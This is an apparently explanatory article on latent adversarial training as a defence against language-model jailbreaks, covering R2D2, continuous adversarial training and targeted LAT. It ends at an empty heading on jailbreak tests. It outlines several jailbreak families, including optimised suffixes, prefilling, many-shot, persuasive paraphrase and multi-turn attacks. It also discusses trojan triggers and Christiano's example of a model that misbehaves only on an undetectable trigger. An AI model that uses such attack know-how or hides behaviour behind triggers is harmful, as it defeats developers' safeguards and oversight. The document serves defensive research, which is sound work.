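# Latent adversarial training as an alternative to enumerating jailbreak styles

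## Why not simply train on every known jailbreak?

Latent adversarial training (LAT) is a method for making neural networks, and in recent years especially large language models, harder to push into behaviour that their developers have tried to train out. During training, an algorithm adds small disturbances to the vectors the model computes internally, chosen to make it fail. The training then adjusts the model until it behaves well despite them. One use is defending against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce harmful content it was trained to refuse.

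A simpler defence is to collect jailbreaks as people find them and train the model to refuse each one. Developers do this, and it helps. Understanding its limits requires a rough idea of how a model gets from a request to an answer.

### From a request to an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To write an answer, the system picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. Nearly all current models use an architecture called the transformer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes it in terms of the residual stream, a vector at each token position to which every layer adds its result.

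The stream begins with a lookup. Each token has its own vector, the embedding, usually a few thousand numbers long. Every layer then adds to the stream twice. An attention block gathers information from the vectors at the current and earlier positions and adds a weighted mixture of it; a feed-forward block then works on each position separately and adds its own output. For position $i$ and layer $l$:

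$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^l(X_{\le i}^{l-1}) + \mathrm{FFN}^l(x_i^{\mathrm{mid},l})$$

Here $X_{\le i}^{l-1}$ stands for the incoming vectors up to position $i$, and $x_i^{\mathrm{mid},l}$ for the vector after attention's output is added. After the last layer, another matrix converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

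The vectors a model computes between input and output are called hidden activations, or latents. A user can influence them only by choosing tokens from a finite vocabulary, but a researcher with access to the model's internals can shift them by any amount in any direction. Each layer adds its output to a running sum passed to the next layer, so a shift at one layer carries through to later ones.

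A chat model is a language model that its developer has fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller, more selective body of text) to follow instructions and hold a dialogue. Software wraps each message in a chat template, a fixed set of marker tokens that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) focuses on the activations at the markers just after the instruction, when the model has processed the whole request but has not begun its reply.

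### Refusal training and the ways around it

A model that has only been pre-trained tends to continue a harmful request much as it would any other text. Refusal training changes this by showing the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or by training it toward the answers that raters prefer. People also attack the model by hand, a practice called red teaming, and developers use the findings in further training. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for attacks and defences, credits this combination with substantial gains. The model often learns a general habit of recognising and declining harmful requests.

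Jailbreaks get around the habit in many ways. The main families are these:

- Optimised suffixes: Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) appends a string of tokens, usually gibberish, which a search guided by the model's own gradients has tuned to make a harmful answer likely.
- Rewriting by another model: in PAIR and TAP a second language model rewords the request, reads the reply and tries again, and TAP explores the rewordings as a branching tree.
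- Persuasive paraphrase (PAP): the request comes back with an argument or appeal that makes it sound legitimate.
- Human templates: users circulate role-play scenarios and similar framings with a slot for the request. AutoDAN, an automated relative, starts from such templates and evolves them with a genetic algorithm.
- Many-shot: a long prompt piles up examples of an assistant complying.
- Prefilling: the attacker supplies the opening words of a compliant answer and the model carries on from there.
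- Translation: the request arrives in another language, often one that is rare in the training data.
- Change of tense: a request for instructions becomes a question about how people did the thing in the past.
- Multi-turn: the attacker spreads the request over several messages, none of which need look harmful alone.

All of these are text-level attacks, meaning they consist of actual words or tokens. The list is not complete. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) also mentions encoded prompts and pictures made of keyboard characters, and describes developers as caught in a game of cat and mouse with each newly discovered exploit.

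The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which it gets a harmful answer. A judge, normally another language model, determines which answers count as harmful. HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text-only. Its judge counts a clear attempt as a success even if the answer is poor, such as a keylogger script with a bug, so that a model's incompetence isn't mistaken for safety. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), the judge approximates human ratings about as well as GPT-4 does.

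### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training (AT) means training a model on inputs or internal states chosen to make it fail. The idea comes from image classifiers, where researchers found that tiny changes to a picture could change the label. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, give the standard formulation:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in T(x)} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big]$$

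For an input $x$ with desired output $y$, the inner maximisation in the formula searches for the change $\delta$ that gives the model $f_\theta$ the highest loss $\mathcal{L}$, a number that grows as the output moves further from $y$. The adversary can only make changes in the set $T(x)$. The outer minimisation then updates the weights $\theta$ to reduce this worst-case loss, averaged over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. Training alternates between the two steps, so the adversary always works against the current version of the model.

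The difficulty of the inner maximisation depends mostly on $T(x)$. For an image, $T(x)$ is a small ball around the original picture, and because pixels can be changed slightly, gradients can guide the search for a damaging change. Tokens are discrete, so they cannot be adjusted in this way. If $T(x)$ is the set of 20-token suffixes an attacker might append, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ candidates, and the inner maximisation becomes a combinatorial search. GCG does this search tolerably well, but Mazeika and colleagues still needed 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, to produce one suffix against a 7-billion-parameter model.

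### R2D2

An earlier group had tried adversarial training on a fixed set of harmful prompts, with poor results. Mazeika and colleagues wanted attacks that would adapt as the model changed. Their method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), saves time by improving existing attacks instead of starting each search from scratch. It keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts, each paired with the opening of the harmful answer it is meant to elicit. At every training step, the algorithm draws eight prompts from the pool, improves their suffixes with five rounds of GCG against the current model, and then updates the model's weights. Every 50 steps, it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the suffixes varied.

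The weight update combines three losses. If $x_i$ is an attack prompt, $t_i$ its harmful target and $t_{\text{refusal}}$ a fixed refusal, two of them are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}} = -\log\big(1 - f_\theta(t_i \mid x_i)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}} = -\log f_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}} \mid x_i)$$

The away loss lowers the probability of the harmful answer, and the toward loss raises the probability of the refusal. The third loss is an ordinary fine-tuning loss on harmless conversations, included to keep the model useful. Without a loss like this, a model can lower the other two by refusing everything.

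The R2D2 run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. Generating a new suffix for every prompt drawn over the 500 steps, at 20 minutes each, would have taken about 1,300 GPU-hours. But R2D2 is still slow for a model this small. Xhonneux and colleagues put a single R2D2 weight update at 1,568 seconds on one A100, against 3.2 seconds for their own method, which perturbs the embeddings instead of changing the text. The exact ratio is uncertain because they count 2,000 training steps for R2D2 while its inventors count 500, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

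What did the effort buy? The R2D2 model started from Mistral 7B, an open base model, and its natural comparison is Zephyr 7B, a chat model built on the same base whose makers gave it no training to avoid harmful outputs. Llama 2 7B Chat makes a useful third, because Meta put it through several rounds of manual red teaming. These are attack success rates in per cent over HarmBench's text behaviours, from Mazeika and colleagues:

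| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5 | 5.5 | 32.5 |
| AutoDAN | 75.0 | 17.0 | 0.5 |
| Human templates | 66.0 | 13.6 | 0.8 |
| PAP | 32.9 | 24.3 | 2.7 |
| PAIR | 58.8 | 48.0 | 9.3 |
| TAP | 66.5 | 60.8 | 9.3 |

R2D2 improves on Zephyr in every row, so training on one kind of attack gives some protection against others. But the benefit shrinks quickly as the attacks become less like GCG suffixes, and there is hardly any against TAP. Hand-written templates almost never work on Llama 2, as one might expect after its extensive manual red teaming, but GCG succeeds on nearly a third of requests. These results are consistent with the training attacks having caused the pattern, but the table cannot prove it because the three models also differ in other ways.

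Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that R2D2 would refuse to tell a story if the user asked with a blunt imperative, yet would explain how to build a bomb if the user asked politely. Nearly all the harmful requests in its training data were imperatives, so the model had apparently learned to refuse imperatives as well as harmful content. Casper and colleagues think adversarial training generalises poorly partly because networks learn shortcuts like this, based on incidental features of their training examples.

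### What a list leaves open

A cleaner test is to train one model on one family of attack texts, then attack it with a different family. *MIXAT* (2025), a paper on combining attack texts with disturbances to the embeddings, includes such a model as a baseline. The model, PAP-AT, is Zephyr-7B after adversarial training on only persuasive paraphrases, drawn from 40 persuasion strategies. The training reduced the paraphrases' success rate on harmful requests from 87.5% to 2.5%, but GCG suffixes still succeeded on 55%, down from 85%.

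The test set has only 40 requests, so each success is worth 2.5 points and small differences mean little, but the difference here is one success against 22. The paraphrase training did generalise to some other attacks, cutting TAP's success rate from 85% to 5% and PAIR's from 97.5% to 15%. Both attacks also reword a request in fluent language, and the protection seems to have been mostly limited to attacks that share this feature. R2D2 showed the reverse weakness on the same 40 requests, with success rates of 0% for GCG and 65% for PAP.

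Comparisons within one set of tests like this are safer than comparisons between papers. PAIR's success rate against R2D2 is 48% in Mazeika and colleagues' results, 40% in Xhonneux and colleagues' results, and 7.5% in the *MIXAT* tests. The rate evidently depends a good deal on how the researchers run the attack and which requests they use.

A natural response is to train on both kinds of attack, and then on more. Mazeika and colleagues drew a similar lesson from R2D2, suggesting that general robustness may require training on several diverse attacks. Cost is a weaker objection to this plan than R2D2 makes it seem. A full PAP-AT run on Zephyr-7B cost about $9, including less than a dollar to generate the paraphrases, compared with an estimated $192 for R2D2. A developer could afford to train on a fairly long list of attacks as cheap as paraphrasing.

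The harder problem is that someone has to find an attack before it can go on the list. Neither R2D2's nor PAP-AT's adversarial training included human-written templates, and in the *MIXAT* tests these templates succeeded on 45% of requests against R2D2 and 57.5% against PAP-AT. Casper and colleagues point out that adversarial training usually needs examples of a failure in order to fix it, and that the space of possible inputs is far too large to search exhaustively for those examples. They hoped to avoid needing such examples by applying the attack to the model's hidden activations instead of its input text.

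## Why might a disturbance inside the model cover attacks nobody has written?

Computer vision researchers were disturbing hidden layers years before anyone tried it on chatbots. In 2018 Swami Sankaranarayanan and colleagues published a layer-by-layer form of adversarial training for image classifiers and applied it to ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. According to Casper and colleagues, several groups found that such training needed little computing power, made classifiers more robust to small pixel changes, and could also make them more accurate on ordinary images.

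These researchers already knew how to generate the attacks they were defending against. The hope that internal disturbances might also cover unknown attacks came from separate writing about how to guarantee the behaviour of future AI systems.

### From descriptions of inputs to disturbed activations

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed using adversarial training to keep models from behaving unacceptably, but some of the inputs that cause such behaviour may be impossible to produce in advance. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, repeats Christiano's example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes, which no one has publicly factored. A model that misbehaves only when the factors appear in its input would pass every test its developers could give it, because they could not supply the factors. The same problem arises whenever a trigger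 is easier to recognise than to construct.

Christiano proposed that the adversary should only have to describe a situation, in what he called a pseudo-input, and that training should penalise the model if it would misbehave in a situation of that kind. The adversary could describe an input containing the factors of RSA-2048, but not an input that makes the model want to kill everyone, since no model could be safe against a description that already includes the bad outcome. Christiano wanted it to be easy enough for a model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, and also easy for the adversary to find one that exposes a bad model. There is a tension between these aims, and developers using LAT face the same tension when they decide how large a disturbance to allow.

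Hubinger concluded that the scheme would depend on much better tools for looking inside models, since someone has to work out what a model would do in a situation they can only describe. Jermyn (2022), in *Latent Adversarial Training*, suggested skipping the description and having an adversary, the Surgeon, directly change the activations of the model in training, the Agent. To expose the model with the RSA-2048 trigger, the Surgeon only needs to find the internal switch that the factors would flip, not the factors themselves.

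A Surgeon with no limits would always succeed. For example, it could make a language model output a forbidden word by pushing the last layer's activations toward that word, and training against this would achieve nothing useful. Jermyn therefore proposed keeping the Surgeon out of the last few layers, letting it change only perhaps 10% of the activations in any layer, and capping the size of each change.

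Casper and colleagues developed the idea in experiments on models of up to 7 billion parameters. They disturb the model's activations during training to prepare it for inputs unlike those its developers tested, including kinds of attack that do not exist yet. They assume that a real attacker cannot touch the activations, and resistance to latent disturbances is not their goal in itself.

### The relaxation argument

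Split the model at some layer. The part below, $f$, turns a request $x$ into activations, and the part above, $g$, turns the activations into an output. LAT then solves

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

This is the usual adversarial training problem with the disturbance $\delta$ moved from the input to the activations. The perturbation bound $\epsilon$ is the maximum size of the disturbance, usually measured by Euclidean length (the L2 norm). For a harmful request, the desired output $y_i$ is a refusal.

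Now take one harmful request $x$ and a set $A$ of attacks on it. Each attack $a$ turns the request into a new text $a(x)$, which shifts the activations by $\Delta_a = f(a(x)) - f(x)$. If none of these shifts is longer than $\epsilon$, then

$$\max_{a \in A} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(a(x))),\, y\big) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, y\big)$$

The left side is the loss on the most damaging attack text, and the right side is the loss under the most damaging disturbance. The inequality holds because the right side takes its maximum over a set of disturbances that includes every attack's shift. Suppose the model always refuses when the loss is below some level. If the loss under the most damaging disturbance stays below that level, the model refuses every attack in $A$, including those nobody has written or identified.

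Searching for attacks among a model's activations instead of among texts is what mathematicians call a relaxation, which replaces a hard search with an easier one over a larger set. Casper and colleagues point out that the set is larger because no text produces some activations. The larger set may include attacks that developers failed to foresee. But training on it also requires the model to behave well in some states that it will never be in, which can use up capacity or make it refuse too much.

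Casper and colleagues disturb hidden layers, rather than the embeddings or an image's pixels, because they expect a model's representations to become more compressed and abstract from layer to layer. A role-play script and a persuasive paraphrase may share hardly any words, but if both ask for bomb instructions, their activations some way into the model might be fairly close together. A modest bound on the size of the disturbance could then cover many attacks that look very different as text.

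### A two-dimensional example

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show how the argument works. Suppose that a harmful request sits at (3, 1) and that the model refuses whenever the first coordinate exceeds 1. Three attacks shift the request, and training then lowers the threshold for refusal from 1 to 0.2:

| Attack | Shift | Length of shift | New position | Before training | After training |
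|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−2.5, 0.3) | 2.52 | (0.5, 1.3) | answers | refuses |
| B | (−2.2, −0.4) | 2.24 | (0.8, 0.6) | answers | refuses |
| C | (−3, 4) | 5.00 | (0, 5) | answers | answers |

All three attacks work on the original model because they bring the first coordinate below 1. Training limits the adversary's shift to a length of 2.6 and doesn't use any of the three attacks. The adversary's best move is straight left, to (0.4, 1), so the threshold has to fall below 0.4. Here it ends up at 0.2. The model now refuses A and B, whose shifts are shorter than 2.6. C's shift is longer than that, and C still succeeds.

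The adversary's choice of direction matters. In two dimensions, a random push of length 2.6 often moves a point partly to the left, but Llama 2 7B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, where a random push's component along any given direction is typically about 1/64 of its length. Casper and colleagues therefore used random disturbances of the same size as a control, to separate the effect of the adversary's choice from the effect of noise.

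With the lower threshold, the model refuses some harmless questions that it answered before the training, such as one at (0.6, 2), perhaps about how locks work. A bound of 5 would cover C, but the adversary could then reach (−2, 1). The threshold would have to fall below −2, and the model would refuse many more harmless questions.

C did not have to be within the bound for the model to refuse it, though. With a bound of 3.1, the adversary could reach (−0.1, 1), so the threshold would fall below −0.1. The model would then also refuse C at (0, 5), because refusal depends only on the first coordinate and most of C's shift is in the second. A real model might generalise past the bound in a similar way, but the relaxation argument does not guarantee that it will.

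### What the argument needs

For a real model, nobody knows how far attacks move the activations, especially attacks nobody has written yet. Casper and colleagues found the size of a latent disturbance hard to interpret and had no principled way to choose it. They also clipped the disturbed activations to the range of the undisturbed ones in the current batch, to keep the adversary out of irrelevant states. An attack that moves an activation beyond that range is therefore outside the permitted set, however large the bound $\epsilon$ is. The bound also has to be wide enough for the finished model, because if training changes the layers below the disturbance, an attack that started within the bound may end up outside it.

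A comment under Jermyn's post describes a harder case. Suppose that a single activation is very large when the model has seen the factors of RSA-2048 and very small otherwise. A Surgeon limited to small changes could not switch this activation directly. It would have to find a combination of small changes earlier in the network that together switch it, which might be as hard as factoring the number. The commenter suggested limiting the total size of the changes instead, so that the Surgeon could make a few large ones or many small ones. An L2 bound is one such limit, but it still has to be loose enough to let the Surgeon switch the activation.

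The argument also concerns the worst disturbance, which training isn't guaranteed to find. The usual search method, projected gradient descent (PGD), moves the disturbance a little in the direction that raises the loss fastest, shortens it to $\epsilon$ if it has grown too long, and repeats. In the two-dimensional example this leads straight to (0.4, 1). But the loss of a deep network can have many separate peaks, and PGD may climb a low one and miss a higher one elsewhere. Training can even make the search worse by flattening the loss near the training examples, so that the gradient no longer points toward the remaining bad regions. Researchers call this gradient masking and have found it in image classifiers that seemed robust until someone attacked them without using gradients.

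Another problem, which no choice of bound can fix, is that text attacks usually change the number of tokens. Subtracting $f(x)$ from $f(a(x))$ only makes sense if the two texts have the same number of positions. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) shows this mismatch in its formulas for attack and defence. A suffix adds tokens, whereas continuous adversarial training (CAT), the variant that disturbs the token embeddings, only changes the vectors of existing tokens.

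The attack and the training disturbance can differ in position as well as length. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so a suffix leaves the activations of the original request unchanged and acts only through later positions. Unless training also disturbs the template markers at the end of the user's turn, the suffix and the training disturbance directly affect no position in common. Padding the training requests with neutral tokens and disturbing those too could restore the comparison, but only for suffixes no longer than the padding. A role-play script placed before the request creates a different problem because it shifts every token of the request to a later position.

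Finally, the guarantee covers only attacks on requests in the training set, because the permitted disturbances are centred on those requests. Even for these, LAT minimises the total loss, which can be low while the model still fails on a few requests. For harmful requests on topics absent from the data, protection depends on ordinary generalisation. If related requests lie close together in the hidden layers, as Casper and colleagues suppose, the region around one may include its neighbours, but this needs to be tested. For language models, the relaxation argument is a good reason to try LAT, but it is far from a proof that LAT works.

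### A theory of why embedding disturbances help

Fu and Wang looked for a different explanation based on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. They studied it in a setting simple enough for proofs. A prompt consists of $N$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with an answer $y_i$, followed by a query without an answer. Within a prompt, every answer is the same linear function of its input. The function changes with each prompt, so the model has to infer it from the examples. The model is one layer of attention without the softmax, preceded by an embedding matrix $W^E$ that corresponds to a language model's token lookup.

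During training, an adversary shifts the embedding of each example by up to $\epsilon$. At test time, an attacker changes the last $M$ examples by up to $\rho$ each, but does so before the embedding step, as a user who can only alter the text would have to. The robust risk $\mathcal{R}$ measures the model's expected squared error under the worst attack of this kind. Fu and Wang prove that

$$\mathcal{R} \;\le\; \mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4}\right) + \mathcal{O}(1)$$

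where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the trained embedding matrix, the factors by which it stretches vectors in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. The training bound $\epsilon$ appears only in the denominator. With the rest held fixed, then, a wider bound on the embeddings lowers the ceiling on the error from attacks on the input. Fu and Wang take this to be the main reason why CAT protects language models against jailbreaks written as text.

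The result gives an upper bound on the error, and lowering that bound doesn't necessarily lower the error. The final $\mathcal{O}(1)$ term also remains however large $\epsilon$ becomes. The formula for the trained model's prediction suggests why. It has $\epsilon^2$ inside a matrix inverse, so if the embedding matrix stays the same, the prediction shrinks toward zero as $\epsilon$ grows. A model that always predicts zero is immune to attack but has learned nothing from its examples, like a chatbot that refuses every request.

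The proof makes several simplifications besides the single linear layer and the linear task. Fu and Wang minimise an upper bound on the training loss rather than the loss itself, use a special initialisation in which several blocks of weights are zero, and require the embedding dimension to be no larger than the input dimension. The last assumption is mild because a language model's vocabulary is normally much larger than its embedding dimension. A more serious limitation is that the attacker in the theorem alters examples already in the prompt and never adds any. The attacked prompt is therefore as long as the original, so the theory does not cover the difference in length that makes real suffixes awkward for the relaxation argument.

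CAT protects real models against attacks they weren't trained on. Fu and Wang applied it to six chat models. On Vicuna 7B, without using any attack texts, it cut the success rate of GCG suffixes from 84.6% to 12.6% and that of PAIR's rewritten prompts from 64.4% to 7.8%. But Vicuna's answers became much worse. A judge preferred them to those of an older reference model 76.9% of the time before CAT and 36.7% after.

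The evidence for the theory itself is weaker. Every training run used the same bound, 0.05, so none tests the central claim about $\epsilon$. Fu and Wang tested a second implication of the formula, that a model should be more robust if its embedding matrix has no very large or very small singular values. They added a penalty on the spread of these values, with mixed results. On Llama 2 7B, PAIR's success rate fell from 13.4% under plain CAT to 4.6%, with little change in the quality of answers. On Vicuna, the penalised version gave much better answers but was somewhat easier to attack. On Llama 3.1 8B, the answers became worse, and the success rate of a suffix attack called BEAST rose from 4.4% to 9.0%. The runs with the penalty also weighted the adversarial loss at 0.1, compared with 0.5 for plain CAT, so the differences may not come from the singular values.

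### Tests on held-out attacks

Casper and colleagues tested the idea more directly, by training models with one kind of disturbance and attacking them in other ways. They compared LAT with adversarial training on the inputs and with random latent disturbances. For each method, they tried several bounds on the disturbance, saved the model at several points in training, and scored each saved model on clean data and under attack. The models that no other model beats on both scores form the Pareto frontier, and the area under it summarises the trade-offs a method offers. All the attacks in training were untargeted, meaning they pushed the model away from the desired output without aiming at any particular bad one.

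The image experiment used ResNet-50, a standard classifier, on ImageNet. For LAT, the adversary disturbed the activations near the end of the network, just before the final pooling step. The test used 18 of the 20 attack methods in an existing collection. The researchers left out the other two because those methods make the same kind of small pixel changes as the adversarial training did. LAT improved the area under the frontier, a summary score, by 68% more than input-level training did, and every model on the frontier came from LAT. The 68% figure does not mean that LAT stopped 68% more attacks.

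In most of the runs that trained on pixel changes, most of the saved models were less robust to the held-out attacks than the classifier had been before training. The researchers who assembled the collection had found that such training could help, and Casper and colleagues see no contradiction, because some of their own runs also improved robustness. Still, the result is a problem for a defence that works through a list of known attacks, since training a model against one kind can leave it more exposed to others.

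The gain nearly disappeared in text. The task, taken from *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), was to classify whether a passage describes an injury to a person. The test included passages that people had written to fool such classifiers. Casper and colleagues used DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model suited to classification, and disturbed its third hidden layer, out of 24. LAT improved the area under the frontier by only 1.1% more than the baseline did, and some of the best models came from other methods. LAT did best among models that balanced clean and adversarial performance fairly evenly.

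The two figures are not directly comparable. In the text experiment, the baseline called adversarial training disturbed the embeddings, so it already applied a continuous disturbance inside the model. The 1.1% is the advantage of applying the disturbance three layers deeper. The experiment cannot show whether either method beats training on attack texts.

A third experiment used a chat model, Llama 2 7B Chat. The researchers first fine-tuned it on a mixture of 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, then on desirable ones alone while disturbing layer 4 of 32. They measured how far the model unlearned the undesirable text by its loss on new examples. On BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful and harmless answers, LAT gave a better trade-off than disturbing the embeddings. On a dataset of preferred and rejected answers from Anthropic, the losses on both kinds of text moved together under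 every method, probably because the two kinds were too similar. In all three experiments, the researchers also planted trojans, which are hidden triggers for specific behaviour, and LAT had mixed results in removing them.

Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks. A higher loss on harmful text means the model is less likely to produce that text from the prompts in the dataset, which nobody was rewording to get around a refusal. They also found LAT less predictable and harder to configure than input-level training. For later work, they suggested a targeted adversary with looser limits that would try to force specific harmful outputs while the model learned never to produce them.

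## How does targeted latent adversarial training work, and how well did it resist jailbreaks?

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024) trained chat models to refuse harmful requests while an algorithm, the targeted adversary, pushed the models' hidden activations toward a specific harmful answer. Unlike Casper and colleagues, they tested the trained models against jailbreaks. They also used the method to remove planted triggers and to make models forget dangerous knowledge. Stephen Casper co-supervised the work, which appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

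### Requests, refusals and harmful answers

Each training example contains a harmful request $x$, a refusal $c$ and a harmful answer $r$. The letters $c$ and $r$ stand for "chosen" and "rejected", terms from training on human preferences.

Language models wrote the harmful requests, the harmful answers and the refusals. The researchers showed Mistral 7B a few requests from AdvBench, a published list of harmful instructions, and had it write more of the same kind. They dropped requests that were unusually short or long, grouped the rest by similarity and kept one from each group to make the set varied. Zephyr 7B, a chat model not trained to avoid harmful outputs, wrote the harmful answers. Llama 2 7B Chat was instructed to refuse the requests, and it wrote the refusals.

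The requests imitate AdvBench's plain instructions, so the data contain no optimised suffixes, role-play scripts or persuasive paraphrases. A developer still needs examples of outputs the model should never produce, but these are easier to list than all the ways people might try to obtain them.

### The attack loss and the defence loss

Write $P_\delta(a \mid x)$ for the probability the model gives to answer $a$ after request $x$, when the adversary has added a disturbance $\delta$ to its activations. The adversary looks for the $\delta$ that minimises

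$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -\log P_\delta(r \mid x) \;-\; \log\big(1 - P_\delta(c \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is a toward loss for the harmful answer, and the second is an away loss for the refusal. With $\delta$ held fixed, training then adjusts the model's weights to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{defence}} = -\log P_\delta(c \mid x) \;-\; \log\big(1 - P_\delta(r \mid x)\big)$$

The model's training loss is the attack loss with the refusal and the harmful answer swapped. Like R2D2's loss, it has one term that pushes the model toward the refusal and another that pushes it away from the harmful answer. The attack perturbs the model's activations, whereas R2D2's attack adds a suffix to the text.

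The away term is useful only if it applies to each token separately, given the tokens before it. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which is tiny for all but very short answers. If $P_\delta(r \mid x)$ meant the probability of the whole answer, the away term would therefore be close to zero whatever the model did. Sheshadri and colleagues write out the equivalent loss per token for their unlearning experiments.

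Because the loss is computed token by token, the training also trains the model not to continue a harmful answer that has already begun. For example, the loss on the tenth token of a harmful answer is computed with the first nine tokens as input. A prefilling attack creates the same situation. Refusal training without any disturbance also trains for this, as long as it includes the away term.

As in R2D2, a third loss keeps the model useful. It uses harmless conversations from a dataset called UltraChat, with no disturbance, and comes in two forms:

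$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log P_\theta(y_b \mid x_b), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \mathrm{KL}\big[\,P_{\theta^*}(y_b \mid x_b)\,\big\|\,P_\theta(y_b \mid x_b)\,\big]$$

The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce UltraChat's answer $y_b$ to a harmless prompt $x_b$. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the predicted probabilities of the model in training are from those of $\theta^*$, a frozen copy of the original model.

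The researchers used the SFT loss for Llama 2 and the KL loss for Llama 3, and generally got better results with the KL loss. They suspect this is because a capable model may already write better answers than those in the dataset. Learning to copy those answers would then make it worse, whereas the KL loss only discourages it from changing. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the sum of the defence loss and either the SFT or the KL loss.

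### How the adversary searches

The adversary disturbs the residual stream at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. Both Llama models have 32 layers. Each of the four disturbances has its own L2 bound:

$$h^{l} \leftarrow h^{l} + \delta^{l}, \qquad \|\delta^{l}\|_2 \le \epsilon, \qquad l \in \{8, 16, 24, 30\}$$

where $h^l$ stands for the activations at layer $l$. Sheshadri and colleagues found that disturbing several layers usually worked better than disturbing one, and settled on four roughly evenly spaced layers as a rule of thumb. They chose the bound by trying a range of values.

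The four disturbances accumulate. The one at layer 8 changes everything the later layers compute, and the adversary adds another at layer 16. By layer 30, the activations may be further from their original values than any single bound would allow. The adversary can therefore produce a wider range of activations, but it is also harder to work out which text attacks fall within that range, as the relaxation argument requires.

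Projected gradient descent (PGD) adjusts all four disturbances together to lower the attack loss, keeping each within its own bound. The model's weights stay fixed during the search.

The adversary can only disturb positions in the prompt. Both losses involve two answers, which have different tokens and usually different lengths, so a disturbance fitted to the positions of one answer would make little sense for the other. The restriction also limits the effect of the disturbance at layer 30, which is close to the output. Jermyn had worried that an adversary near the end of the network could force the model to say a particular word. This adversary might still be able to do that for the first token of the answer, because the model predicts it from the end of the prompt. It can influence later tokens only through attention in the few remaining layers.

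In outline, one training step looks like this:

```
draw harmful examples (x, c, r) and harmless examples (x_b, y_b)
create disturbances d[8], d[16], d[24], d[30] on the prompt positions of x

repeat for a fixed number of PGD steps:            # weights fixed
    attack = -log P(r | x, d) - log(1 - P(c | x, d))
    for each layer l:
        move d[l] a small step that lowers attack
        if length(d[l]) > eps: shorten d[l] to eps

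defence = -log P(c | x, d) - log(1 - P(r | x, d))  # d fixed
benign  = SFT loss or KL loss on (x_b, y_b)        # no disturbance
update the weights to lower defence + benign
```

### One request, one training step

Suppose a user asks for instructions to make a bomb, the refusal begins with "Sorry" and the harmful answer begins with "Sure". The table shows the probabilities for the first token of the answer during one training step. These probabilities are invented, and a real weight update would change them much less.

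| Stage | P("Sorry") | P("Sure") | Attack loss | Defence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 0.95 | 0.01 | 7.60 | 0.06 |
| After the search | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 2.12 |
| Same disturbance, new weights | 0.45 | 0.40 | 1.51 | 1.31 |

At first the model refuses confidently. The defence loss is only 0.06, so the model would learn almost nothing more from this request through ordinary refusal training. The search then finds a disturbance under which the model is more likely to comply than refuse. This raises the defence loss to 2.12, which is large enough to change the weights substantially. After the update, the same disturbance no longer makes "Sure" the more likely token.

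### Why aim at a particular answer?

On a harmful request, an untargeted adversary only maximises $-\log P_\delta(c \mid x)$, the loss on the refusal. This could make the model comply, but it could also make it produce gibberish or change the subject. For example, the adversary could cut the probability of "Sorry" to 0.02 and spread the rest over unrelated words. That would raise the loss, but it wouldn't give an attacker the bomb instructions they wanted.

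In principle, untargeted training protects more broadly, because a model that refused under every disturbance within the bound would also refuse under those that push it toward compliance. But PGD finds one disturbance at a time, and training lasts a limited number of steps. An untargeted adversary may use many of those steps on confused states that no jailbreak would cause. Targeting concentrates the steps on states in which the model is about to give a harmful answer.

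The effect of the away term in the defence loss, $-\log(1-p)$, also depends on the adversary's aim. Its gradient is weak when $p$, the probability of the harmful token, is close to zero. If the disturbance reduces the model to gibberish, the harmful answer is very unlikely, so the away term has almost no effect on the weights. A targeted disturbance makes the harmful answer likely, so the away term has a strong effect.

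### The jailbreak tests

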